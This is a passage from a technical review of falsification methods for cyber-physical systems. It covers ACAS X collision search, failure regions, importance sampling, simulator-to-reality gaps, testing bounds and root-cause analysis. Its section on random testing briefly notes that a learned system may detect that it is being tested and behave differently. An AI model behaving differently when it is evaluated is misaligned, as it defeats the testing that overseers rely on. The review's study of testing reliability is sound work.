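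Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. Their algorithm chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting the manoeuvres directly. Repeating the same seeds reproduced the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told the first pilot to climb but before the pilot responded. The first aircraft then began its climb from below the second, and the instruction to reverse came too late.

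The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some exposed a fault in how ACAS X coordinates instructions, which it does between pairs of aircraft. All three aircraft could receive conflicting messages, and none of them would get out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The search can only be as realistic as its model of what is likely. Some simulated near collisions happened because a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues point out that this is rarer than the model assumed, since real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. Redesigning ACAS X to prevent these cases would also have caused more unnecessary warnings for everyone else.

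They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and the existing system, TCAS, did not. This is useful when replacing an old system with a new one, because it excludes encounters that neither could have handled. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 such encounters. The opposite search, for encounters where only TCAS failed, found 39, which agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X warns later, a feature that reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

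### A region around a known failure

Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, start with one counterexample and look for a box around it in which nearly every point fails. They cannot prove this for a black-box system, so they draw random points from a candidate box and accept it only if all of them fail. The number of points depends on how sure the engineer wants to be. If only 99% of a box failed, 300 random points would all fail about 5% of the time, so 300 failures in a row are fairly strong evidence that more than 99% of the box fails.

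They tried this on an earlier version of the automatic transmission. Seven numbers, each between 0 and 100, described the throttle over 30 seconds. A run failed if both the vehicle speed and the engine speed exceeded their limits. A falsification tool had found a failure at (56.7, 96.6, 91.9, 99.9, 98.6, 95.7, 69.6).

The usual way to find out which of these numbers matter is to change one at a time. That suggested that almost nothing did. The fifth number had to be at least 20, and each of the others could take any value. But the box told a different story. The second, third, fifth and sixth numbers all had to stay close to their original values. The first could vary more widely, and the fourth and seventh didn't matter. (The seventh took effect only when the simulation ended.)

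The two results do not contradict each other. Suppose a system fails whenever two inputs add up to 150 or more, and the known failure is at (100, 100). Either input can fall to 50 while the other stays at 100, but if both fall to 50, the total is 100 and the system passes. The largest square box in which everything fails runs from 75 to 100 for both inputs. Ranges found one at a time are valid only while everything else stays the same, so an engineer should not combine them into a failure region.

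### Dividing up the whole range

A box around a known failure gives no information about failures elsewhere. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides up the whole range. It first runs some tests and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. It then works like branch and bound, except that the bounds are statistical instead of proven. Part-X marks an area as violating the requirement if even the highest plausible margin there is below 0, and as satisfying it if even the lowest is above 0. It splits any other area and tries again.

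Each piece has its own Gaussian process, which helps when the margin jumps, for example where a car changes gear. Part-X keeps testing the areas it has already marked and withdraws a mark if new results contradict it. Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the user wants to know about every failing point, however slight the violation, so severity matters little here. The final result includes an estimate of the *falsification volume*, the share of the range that fails.

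At ARCH-COMP, Part-X found inputs that broke the transmission's speed limit in all ten trials, using about 31 simulations on average. Its 95% bounds put the falsification volume between 0 and 0.056%, which is consistent with random testing having found no failures.

Other bounds were clearly wrong. For a requirement that the transmission stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, Part-X found a failure in every trial but gave both bounds as 0. Random testing needed about 74 simulations to find a failure, which suggests that more than 1% of the range fails. For one requirement on a line of five cars following each other, Part-X found no failures and gave both bounds as 0, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures in eight of ten trials. Part-X probably gave bounds of 0 because it does not classify the area around a small cluster of failures as violating, so the cluster adds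 nothing to the estimated volume.

As in scenario discovery, even an accurate estimate of volume gives the failure rate only if all inputs are equally likely. In the example with two inputs, A fills a quarter of the search range but has a probability of only 0.135%.

### Searching for the boundary

Designers often need to know which settings are safe, and they can work this out for the whole range from the boundary between pass and fail. *On Bayesian Search for the Feasible Space Under Computationally Expensive Constraints* (Rahat and Wood, 2020) is motivated by a nuclear plant where a single simulation takes 5 to 30 minutes, so operators cannot simulate every setting they consider. The aim is to run a few simulations and build a model from them that predicts pass or fail for any setting.

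The search fits a Gaussian process to each requirement and chooses the next test by multiplying the predicted probability of passing, the predicted probability of failing and a measure of the model's uncertainty. The product of the first two is 0.25 when passing and failing are predicted to be equally likely, and less than 0.05 when either has a predicted probability of 95%. The third directs tests to settings with little data nearby. Rahat and Wood report that the method worked well on five test problems with 2 to 15 variables, using only 11 simulations per variable.

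One weakness is that their uncertainty measure, *entropy*, depends on the units of the response. With a single requirement, entropy is negative when the prediction's standard deviation is below about 0.24 units. A point on the boundary then scores worse than one far from it, so the search could start avoiding the boundary it should map. Measuring the response in smaller units would prevent this.

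Mapping the whole boundary is wasteful if the engineer only wants the failure rate of one design. In the example, inputs near (3, 6) are about 66 million times less likely than inputs near (3, 0), although both points lie on the boundary of A. Buckingham and colleagues therefore concentrate their tests on parts of the boundary close to the design they are considering. They were looking for the most reliable design, and on many test problems their methods did better than earlier ones, including one that explored the boundary evenly. The cells in a memory chip need very low failure rates because there are so many of them. The highest acceptable failure probability for each cell is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 million.

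### From failures found to a failure rate

A directed search looks for failures, so the share of its tests that fail is far higher than the failure rate in use. Lee and colleagues' search found a path to a near collision, however improbable, from 18% of the starting positions it tried. In simulations of a later version of ACAS X on two large sets of encounters, near collisions occurred in only about 2 of every 10,000 encounters in one set and 4 of every 10,000 in the other.

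Random sampling from the real distribution of inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it takes many tests. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that a failure probability of 1 in 10ʳ needs about 10ʳ⁺² samples for an error of 10%. A needs about 74,000 samples, and B needs over a billion.

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer. The engineer draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which failures are common, and then gives each test a weight

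w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

to correct for having chosen it too often or too seldom. Her estimate of the failure rate is the total weight of the failing tests divided by the number of all tests, including those that passed.

Suppose she draws x₁ from a bell curve around 3 instead of 0. Half of her tests will fail, which is 370 times the true rate. To correct for this, she weights each failure by exp(4.5 − 3x₁), so a failure at x₁ = 3 counts as 0.011 of a failure and one at x₁ = 4 as 0.0006. The weighted failure rate averages 0.00135, the correct value. She needs about 340 tests for an error of 10%, instead of 74,000.

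The correction requires knowing q. An optimiser that uses earlier results to choose each new test has no simple q, so she can't just weight the failures it found. She can use those failures to decide where q should be high, then draw new tests from q. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that people commonly use a fitted model of the system to decide where q should be high.

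The other danger is a q that almost never produces some of the failures. With the bell curve around 3, a test has almost no chance of landing in B, so the estimate will nearly always leave B out. If one test did land there, its weight would be about 290 million, and with 340 tests the estimated probability would be above 800,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem *under-coverage*.

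Drawing a tenth of the tests from the original distribution prevents such extreme weights, because q is then at least a tenth of p everywhere and no weight can exceed 10. The engineer still can't estimate the probability of B this way, because a few hundred tests will almost certainly contain no example of it. She has to draw some of her tests from around (−5, 0), and she will know to do so only if an earlier search has found B. A search for the nearest or likeliest failure would have returned A, so she also needs a search for the lowest margin or for a varied set of failures.

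## What follows for the real system when a failure is found, or none is?

Whether a search of a fitted model or simulator finds a failure or finds none, the result is only a prediction about the real system. Predicted failures are wrong more often than the model's average accuracy suggests, because a search for extreme responses also finds the settings where the model's errors are largest.

### How a search picks out the model's errors

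Suppose that a system's true response is 10 at every setting and that anything below 7 is a failure, so the system never fails. An engineer fits a model whose predictions have independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 1 in 740 predictions is below 7. But if she searches 10,000 of them for the lowest, she will typically find a value of about 6.15, a failure that does not exist in the real system. About 14 of the 10,000 predictions will be false failures like this.

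A more thorough search makes the problem worse. The lowest of 100 predictions would be about 7.5, which passes, but the lowest of a million would be about 5.1. An exact solver in effect checks every setting, so it will find the model's largest underestimate. Halving the model's errors would raise the lowest of 10,000 predictions to about 8.1 and remove the false failure.

In most systems the true response varies too, so a very low prediction is due partly to a low true response and partly to error. Suppose the true responses are spread around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The lowest of 10,000 predictions is then about 4.6, which looks like a clear failure. On average, half of the shortfall from 10 is error, so the true response at that setting is about 7.3, and the chance that it really fails is only about one in three. Forward optimisers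 have the same problem, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse. The setting that looks best on the model usually performs worse on the system than the model predicted.

### Replaying the failure and refitting the model

SMLP's remedy is to go back to the system. Brauße and colleagues describe a refinement loop with four steps:

1. Search the model for a stable witness to failure.
2. Run the system at settings inside the witness's stability region, using the input that caused the failure or values close to it.
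3. If the system fails too, stop, because the failure is real.
4. Otherwise, add the new samples to the training data, refit the model and search again.

The user can give the new samples extra weight, so that the refitted model is most accurate in the suspected region. The model doesn't have to match the system everywhere, as long as the user's question has the same answer for both. Brauße and colleagues expect the first model to be poor around the witness, because the original samples seldom include many points close to the region a search later picks out.

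In the example where the true response is always 10, each error affects only one setting, so each replay removes one false failure. The engineer would need about 14 replays to remove them all, which is far less work than testing 10,000 settings.

However, the loop checks the model only where the model predicts a failure. Suppose one of the settings has a true response of 6. There is a 16% chance that the model predicts 7 or more for it, and the loop would then not test it. Refitting might, by luck, change the predictions nearby and expose the failure.

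Other tools use similar loops. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network on runs of a system, search the network for a counterexample and replay it on the system. If the system passes, they add a constraint that excludes the false counterexample from the next search instead of retraining the network. This saves time, but the network's error remains, so the next candidate may come from the same faulty area. The loop in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) is closer to SMLP's. It adds each run that did not reproduce the failure to the data and relearns the model.

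### Are wide regions more trustworthy?

Brauße and colleagues prefer wide stability regions because they argue that a wider region gives a better chance of reproducing the failure on the real system. This is certainly true if each of the model's errors affects only one setting. In the example, one prediction in 740 falls below 7 by chance, but the probability that the predictions for three particular neighbouring settings all do so is about 1 in 400 million.

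Width also helps when the model slightly misplaces the edge of a failure region. Suppose boards fail in the model when the trace is shorter than 1.5 inches, but real boards fail only below 1.3 inches. A witness at 1.45 inches with a radius of 0.05 inches is a false alarm, because every real board in its region works. With a radius of 0.4 inches, the centre can be no higher than 1.1 inches, where real boards do fail.

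But a wide region does not protect against a model that is wrong throughout it. Suppose that nobody simulated a trace shorter than 2 inches, and that the fitted curve drops to 2.5 dB there although real boards would reach 3.5 dB. SMLP could then certify a failure region almost 2 inches wide in which every real board works. Such errors are probably more common than isolated ones, because fitted curves are usually smooth and neighbouring predictions therefore share most of their error. They are also to be expected if, as Brauße and colleagues say, there are few samples near the witness.

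Replaying a few settings from across the region on the real system therefore gives better evidence than a large radius. If at least half of the region failed there, five settings chosen at random would all pass at most about 3% of the time.

### From one simulator to another

Many engineers search a simulator instead of a fitted model. A simulator is based on physics, so it should be wrong less often, but failures found in it don't always recur outside it.

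*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 traffic scenarios with two self-driving systems, each in a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulators give the driving software the exact position of everything and use simplified equations for the car's motion. The detailed ones model the car's physics much more closely and, for one system, its laser sensor too. Failure was defined the same way in both, for example as coming within a metre of a pedestrian while still moving.

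For one driving system, only 6.5% of the failures in the simple simulator recurred in the detailed one, and for the other, only 9.3% did. The simple simulators also found only 11.3% and 25.4%, respectively, of the failures in the detailed ones. The paper may have swapped these two pairs of figures, because its text and its percentages disagree about whether the simple simulators more often produced false failures or missed real ones. Even if it did, roughly three quarters or more of the simple simulators' failures did not recur in the detailed ones.

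For one of the systems, scenarios that failed in the simple simulator were less likely to fail in the detailed simulator than those that passed (6.5% compared with 18.1%). If the figures are swapped, these rates become 11.3% and 28.7%. Relying on the simple simulator would have led a search away from the failures that mattered.

Failures are more likely to recur in other simulators if the search uses two simulators instead of one. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) looked for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. They re-ran each failure five times in simulators that the search had not used, and counted it as valid only if the car left its lane every time. On average, 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches were valid, compared with 70% when the search tried each road in two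 simulators and favoured roads on which the simulators agreed.

This comparison is slightly uneven, because a failure from a single simulator had to recur in two others, while a failure from a pair had to recur in only one. The results also depended heavily on the system. For the best pair, 99% and 98% of failures were valid for two of the lane-keeping systems, but only 25% were for the third. A failure that recurs in every simulator could still come from an error they share, such as tyres that grip less well than real ones.

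### From a simulator to the real machine

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that researchers seldom measure whether a robot program that passes in simulation also works on the robot.

One early comparison is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which used a detailed 3D copy of a test track in California. In its scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run failed if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases failed. The researchers then ran two failing cases and five passing ones on the real track, several times each, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

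| Case | Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation (metres) | Closest distance in each run on the track (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| 2 | Fail | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 |
| 3 | Pass | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| 4 | Pass | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 |
| 5 | Pass | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 |
| 6 | Pass | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |
| 7 | Pass | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

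Five of the eight track runs of cases that failed in simulation also failed, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that passed in simulation, 14 also passed. The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres in a case that had looked comfortably safe in simulation.

Both failing cases passed on the track at least once, so a single replay could have led the researchers to dismiss a real danger. Part of the variation probably came from the equipment, since somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. More replays would have helped, but eight people needed half a day to set up the track, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

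Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, had a larger sample. They tested a small rover that uses a neural network to steer from camera images. Their search added circular patches of noise to the images and looked for patterns of patches that would make the rover leave its course. They chose 30 patterns that had done so in simulation and 30 that had not, then ran each once on the physical rover. They had simulated each pattern twice, which gave 120 comparisons:

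| | Real rover left its course | Real rover stayed on course |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left its course | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on course | 28 | 31 |

When a pattern failed in simulation, the real rover also failed 95% of the time. But the real rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, so predicting failure every time would already have been right 72% of the time. Simulated passes were much less reliable, and 47% of them were wrong.

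These results differ sharply from the 6.5% and 9.3% in the driving study. One likely reason is that the noise goes straight into the rover's neural network in both simulation and reality, so the simulator's physics affects the result less. The driving failures depended more on exact speeds and distances, which the simple simulators only approximate. A recurrence rate for one kind of failure may therefore not apply to another.

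Simulation may be better at identifying which variables matter than at finding the values at which failures begin. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a study of robots that pick up and place objects, cites earlier work suggesting that the same variables usually cause failures on the real robot, even when the thresholds differ. If that holds for circuit boards, a designer could learn from simulation that she should look at the package path, but she would still need real boards to decide how long it can be. Robot engineers in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) found that simulated failures matched ones they had seen on real robots, but still recommended retesting in the real world.

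### Failures caused by the simulator or the test

Some failures come from errors in the simulator itself. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot arm has to put a can in a basket. Once the can is in the basket, the physics software sometimes calculates that it overlaps the basket's thin wall by about 2 centimetres, although the two are not touching. The software removes the overlap within a single 4-millisecond step, which throws the can out of the basket at several metres per second, and the benchmark records a failure.

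One robot-control program failed 44 times on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained an event of this kind. Simply repeating the runs would reproduce the error, so Zhou and colleagues replayed the robot's recorded actions after changing one setting in the physics software, which limits how fast the software can push overlapping objects apart. On the can task, 18 of the 23 failed runs then succeeded. They traced the problem to a fixed threshold in the software's collision detection. With a smaller threshold, the program succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before.

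A reversed search is likely to find such errors, just as it finds the errors of a fitted model, because they produce extreme responses. In one of these runs, a can flew out of a basket at 22 metres per second, which would look like an exceptionally bad failure.

A system can also fail a test that no system could pass. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of an autopilot that had to bring an aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. One rule learned from the results was that the autopilot failed whenever, for the first 300 seconds, the nose pointed down by at least 28 degrees and the throttle was at most 0.1. According to the aircraft's handbook, a pilot must raise the throttle and not point the nose down in order to climb, so these failures do not indicate a fault in the autopilot.

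Jodat and colleagues found 56 such rules for the autopilot and used the handbook to confirm that 47 of them described unsuitable inputs. They could not tell whether the other nine pointed to real faults. For a second system, which manages network traffic, an expert confirmed that all seven rules described more traffic than the network could carry. These proportions don't show how common spurious failures are in general, because the researchers selected rules that predicted failure with 100% confidence, and impossible tests are especially likely to produce such rules.

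If an engineer thinks an input is impossible, she can add it to the limits on the settings so that the search leaves it out, but she should do this only if the input really can't occur. For example, a pilot might point the nose down by mistake, and Jodat and colleagues suggest using the rules to build safeguards against such errors. Some impossible inputs combine values that are each normal. ROBOGATE gives the example of mass and size, which are linked for objects of the same density. A search that varies them separately could test a large metal block that weighs almost nothing.

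### When the model contains no failure

If an exact solver reports that there is no failure region, its proof covers only the model, and only regions at least as wide as the stability region. The solver's tolerance can make that minimum width slightly larger. The model may still contain narrower failures, and the real system may contain failures of any width.

Brauße and colleagues suggest searching again with a stricter requirement, a smaller radius or both. For example, the user could replace "at least 3" with "at least 3.01". If the solver finds a counterexample, the user replays it on the system. It counts as a failure only if it violates the original requirement there. If it doesn't, the user can add the new samples to the model or tighten the requirement further.

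The larger the model's errors, the more the engineer should tighten the requirement. If she knew that her model was never more than 0.2 dB too high, a proof that every board reaches 3.2 dB on the model would also prove that every real board reaches 3 dB. Tightening the requirement by 0.01 dB allows only for errors of up to 0.01 dB. Usually she knows the typical error but not the largest, which may be in an area where she has no samples.

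A very strict requirement produces many false alarms. In the earlier example, the true response was 10 at almost every setting and 6 at one. The table shows what happens if the engineer replays every setting whose predicted response is below a chosen value.

| Settings she replays | Expected number of false alarms | Chance of missing the real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction below 7 | 14 | 16% |
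| Prediction below 8 | 228 | 2.3% |
| Prediction below 9 | 1,587 | 0.1% |

A smaller radius lets the solver find narrower failures in the model, but some failures may not be in the model at all. Suppose the engineer has sampled boards at every half inch of trace length, and real boards fail in a pit a tenth of an inch wide. There is an 80% chance that none of her samples is in the pit. The fitted curve would then not include the pit, so the solver could not find it at any radius.

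Passes in a simple simulator have the same weakness. SimFusion, a method that Sorokin and colleagues built from their comparison of driving simulators, accepts the simple simulator's result when a classifier predicts that the detailed one would agree. When they re-ran a sample of the accepted passes in the detailed simulator, 20% were failures for one driving system and 16% for the other. Yet SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator for the same length of time. Accepting these passes helped it find failures quickly, but they would be poor evidence that a car was safe.

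If Kundu and colleagues' tool runs out of time before it finds a valid counterexample, it reports that it failed to find one, not that the system is safe.

### When every test of the system passes

Testing the system directly avoids the model's errors but always leaves some settings untested. However many tests the system passes, it could still fail at one of those settings. The engineer can rule this out only by assuming something about how quickly the response can change from one setting to another.

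Suppose that each variable runs from 0 to 1 and that the margin never changes by more than the largest change in any variable. A test with a margin of 0.1 then rules out failure wherever every variable is within 0.1 of its tested value, so it clears a box 0.2 wide. It takes five such boxes to cover the range of one variable, 25 to cover two and 5ᵈ to cover d. No arrangement can use fewer, because each box fills only 1/5ᵈ of the space.

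With 5 variables, this comes to 3,125 tests, which would take less than an hour at one test per second. With 20, it comes to about 95 trillion tests, which would take about three million years at the same rate. Intel's applications of SMLP span this range.

Larger margins reduce the number of tests needed. If every test had a margin of 0.25, each box would be 0.5 wide, and the engineer would need 32 tests for 5 variables or about a million for 20. If only three of the 20 variables had any effect and she knew which three, 125 tests with a margin of 0.1 would be enough.

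The limit on the slope has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the physics of the circuit. She can't safely estimate it from the tests, because a narrow pit has steep sides that the tests may have missed. Some systems have no such limit because their response can jump, as when a car changes gear.

Statistical models such as Gaussian processes need a weaker assumption, that the response is about as smooth in the gaps as it appears to be elsewhere. This assumption can also be wrong. Part-X relies on it and missed the failures in the line of five cars.

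### Random tests and directed tests

Random testing needs no assumption about smoothness, because it answers a different question. It can't show that there are no failures, but it can show that they are rare. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

The chance that all n tests pass is less than 5% if the failure rate p is more than about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n tests without a failure, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, after 3,000 passes, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables, so she needs no more tests for 20 variables than for 5.

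A system can have a low failure rate and still have failures that a directed search finds easily. Random testing never found a violation of the automatic transmission's speed limit, for example, but the directed search CRLFal found one in every trial. Random testing is also impractical when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. To show that a memory cell fails less than once in 100 million times, an engineer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

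The tests also have to follow the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. If they run in a simulator, the bound applies to the failure rate in the simulator, which may be quite different from the real one. And the system has to behave in tests as it does in use, which is not certain for a learned system that can detect that it is being tested.

The 3/n rule does not carry over to a directed search, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a system has one input, equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and fails whenever it is above 0.9. The margin also has a shallow dip at 0.2, where it falls to 0.05 but the system still passes. A search that starts at 0.3 and always moves towards lower margins will settle in the dip and could run 1,000 tests there. Applying the rule to those tests would give a failure rate below 0.3%, but the true rate is 10%.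 Thirty random tests would have a 96% chance of finding a failure.

The more likely a search is to find a failure that exists, the more it should reassure an engineer when it finds nothing. Even a good search can miss one, as ForeSee did in two of its ten trials on the speed limit. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her system has a certain kind of failure, and an 80% chance that her search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the failure exists drops to about 17%. A second unsuccessful search would reduce it to about 4%, provided that the second search is no more likely to miss a failure that the first one missed.

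She can estimate how often her search succeeds by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds, although real faults may be harder to find. If she also wants a bound on the failure rate, she can reserve some of her tests for random sampling and apply the 3/n rule only to those.

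## Does a failure region reveal the cause?

An engineer who has found a failure region and reproduced it on the real system may be tempted to reason like this:

1. The system fails throughout region R.
2. A few conditions describe R.
3. Therefore, those conditions cause the failure.

Brauße and colleagues promise only "root-causing hints", meaning a subset of the parameters and the ranges that explain a failure. Their caution is justified, because the conclusion can be false even when both premises are true.

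If only some of the records in a region fail, the region's conditions are not enough to cause the failure by themselves. The number of conditions also depends on which variables someone chose to record. For example, if heat and low voltage make a chip's signals arrive too late, the region needs one condition on temperature and another on voltage, but it would need only one condition if the table had a column for signal delay.

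### Hot chips from lot B

Suppose chips fail when they are hot and run at low voltage, whichever lot (production batch) they come from. A laboratory tests 200 chips from each of two lots, half hot and half cool. It happens to run lot A at 1.0 volts and lot B at 0.9 volts.

| Lot | Voltage | Temperature | Chips tested | Chips that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | Cool | 100 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | Hot | 100 | 0 |
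| B | 0.9 | Cool | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | Hot | 100 | 100 |

A search of these records finds "hot and lot B", with a failure rate of 100%. "Hot and low voltage" selects the same 100 chips, so it gets the same score, and the program may report only one of them. If nobody recorded the voltage, the search can find only "hot and lot B". Both premises hold, but an engineer who scrapped lot B would see the failures return once hot chips from lot A ran at low voltage.

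Testing a million more chips in the same way would not help. Voltage is a *confounder* because it varies with the lot and also affects the failures, which makes the lot look responsible. *Causal Reasoning in Software Quality Assurance* (2024) describes how to measure a causal effect, either by running a randomised experiment or by adjusting recorded data for confounders. Adjusting for voltage would mean comparing the two lots at the same voltage, but the table has no voltage at which both lots were tested.

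The engineer settles the question with two new tests, one on a hot chip from lot A at 0.9 volts and one on a hot chip from lot B at 1.0 volts.

| What causes hot chips to fail | Lot A at 0.9 volts | Lot B at 1.0 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | Fails | Passes |
| Something about lot B | Passes | Fails |
| Low voltage and lot B together | Passes | Passes |
| Either one alone | Fails | Fails |

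Each explanation predicts a different pair of results. In this example the chip from lot A fails and the one from lot B passes, so the cause is the voltage. In practice she would test several chips of each kind and choose at random which ones get the low voltage. Otherwise another factor, such as the test bench, might vary with the voltage.

The records would have been more useful if the laboratory had run 20 of the 100 hot chips from lot B at 1.0 volts. Those 20 would have passed, so "hot and lot B" would have had a failure rate of 80%, compared with 100% for "hot and low voltage", and the search would have ranked the voltage higher. Even then, the records would not have shown whether low voltage also harms lot A, because no chip from lot A ran at 0.9 volts.

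Real factories often produce this kind of data. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) examines whether to rework production lots to improve their yield. Lots with severe defects probably go to rework more often, so reworked lots could have a lower yield even if rework helps. The study adjusts for each lot's recorded state, but acknowledges that the records may be incomplete. *PORCA* (2024), which covers root cause analysis in partly observed systems, warns that unrecorded parts can create false links between variables and so cause false alarms.

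### When the searcher sets the inputs

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, use the common definition of a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have happened. They conclude that only an experiment can prove that something is a cause. This is a little too strict, since adjusting recorded data for confounders can also give the right answer if none is missed. But an experiment does not depend on knowing all the confounders.

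If the searcher sets the temperature and voltage herself and keeps everything else the same, any difference in results between the failure region and the rest is an effect of those two inputs. This also applies to falsification tools that search for violations by running a system or simulator.

Whether a failure region in a fitted model reveals the cause depends on where the samples came from. SMLP can plan the samples itself, for example with a *full-factorial* design, which tests every combination of a few chosen values for each variable. Such a design would include chips from lot A at 0.9 volts. If the engineer instead fitted a neural network to the 400 records above, the network might predict that those chips fail or that they pass, because no record shows which. An exact solver would then correctly prove a failure region that matches whichever prediction the network made, but the proof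 would add no evidence about the cause.

Even a well-designed experiment doesn't find the faulty component. A failure region such as "hot and low voltage" is compatible with a slow transistor, a long wire or a clock that leaves the signal too little time, and each needs a different repair. *BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes a tool with the same limit, which debugs chains of data-processing programs. The tool treats the chain as a black box, so it can explain a failure only in terms of the parameters somebody can set. Even when those parameters point to one program, an engineer may still have to look for the error inside it.

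### Dropping one condition at a time

Failure regions often include conditions that don't matter. Suppose a search returns "hot, low voltage and lot B". The engineer can start with a failing chip and change one condition at a time. If a chip from lot A still fails when hot and at low voltage, she can drop the lot. If the original chip passes when she raises only the voltage, and also when she only cools it, she keeps both conditions. A condition that covers a range needs more than one test, because a chip that still fails at one value outside the range could pass at another.

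*Delta debugging* automates this for software. Cleve and Zeller start with a version of a program that works and one that fails, and list the changes between them. They call a set of changes *minimal* if it causes the failure and no smaller set within it does. Checking every subset takes too long, since 20 changes have over a million. They therefore settle for a *1-minimal* set, where removing any single change makes the failure disappear, which takes only 20 tests to check.

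To find such a set, the algorithm splits the changes into two halves and tests each half. If one half still fails, it continues with that half. Otherwise it splits the changes into four parts, tests each part, and then tests the changes with each part left out in turn. It keeps any smaller set that fails, and repeats the process with smaller parts until it can remove nothing more.

In one case, a new version of the GNU debugger failed where the old one had worked, and 8,721 changes separated the two. The algorithm found the single change responsible in 470 tests, which took about 25 hours. Grouping the changes by file and by function reduced the number of tests to 97. In another case, printing a certain web page crashed the Mozilla browser. The algorithm cut the 896-line page to one line and a sequence of 95 user actions to three.

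A 1-minimal set can still contain irrelevant changes. Suppose two faulty lines together cause a failure, and the program also contains an opening and a closing bracket, on separate lines, that serve no purpose. Removing only one bracket leaves a program that won't run, so the failure does not appear. The set of four lines is therefore 1-minimal, although the two faulty lines are enough to cause the failure.

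This cannot happen if the failure is *monotone*, meaning that adding more changes to a failing set never stops it from failing. Tao and Xue (2025) point out in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* that this assumption is not always true. It would be false for the chips if slowing the clock gave the signals enough time to arrive, because a hot chip at low voltage would then pass when its clock was also slowed. Tao and Xue use earlier tests to estimate how far the assumption holds, then use that estimate to decide which tests to skip. This cut the processing time of CHISEL, a leading delta-debugging tool, by 59%.

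Delta debugging explains the difference between one failing case and one working case. BugDoc's definitions are closer to a failure region, because they cover every combination of the other parameters:

- A *hypothetical root cause* is a set of conditions that at least one failing run satisfies and no successful run so far does.
- A *definitive root cause* is a set of conditions under which every possible run fails, including those that nobody has tried.
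- A *minimal definitive root cause* is a definitive one that stops being definitive if any condition is removed.

In the chip records, "hot and lot B" is a hypothetical root cause but not a definitive one, because a hot chip from lot B passes at 1.0 volts. "Hot and low voltage" is definitive and minimal.

BugDoc's quickest method takes a failing run and a successful run that have no parameter values in common, then copies values from the successful run into the failing one. Lourenço and colleagues illustrate it with a program that learns to classify data. The failing run used the Iris data set, the gradient boosting method and version 2.0 of a software library. The successful run used the Digits data set, a decision tree and version 1.0. The program still failed when BugDoc switched the data set to Digits, and again when it also switched to the decision tree. It succeeded only after the change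 to version 1.0, which suggests that version 2.0 was at fault. The original records could not have shown this, because the only run with version 2.0 was also the only one with gradient boosting.

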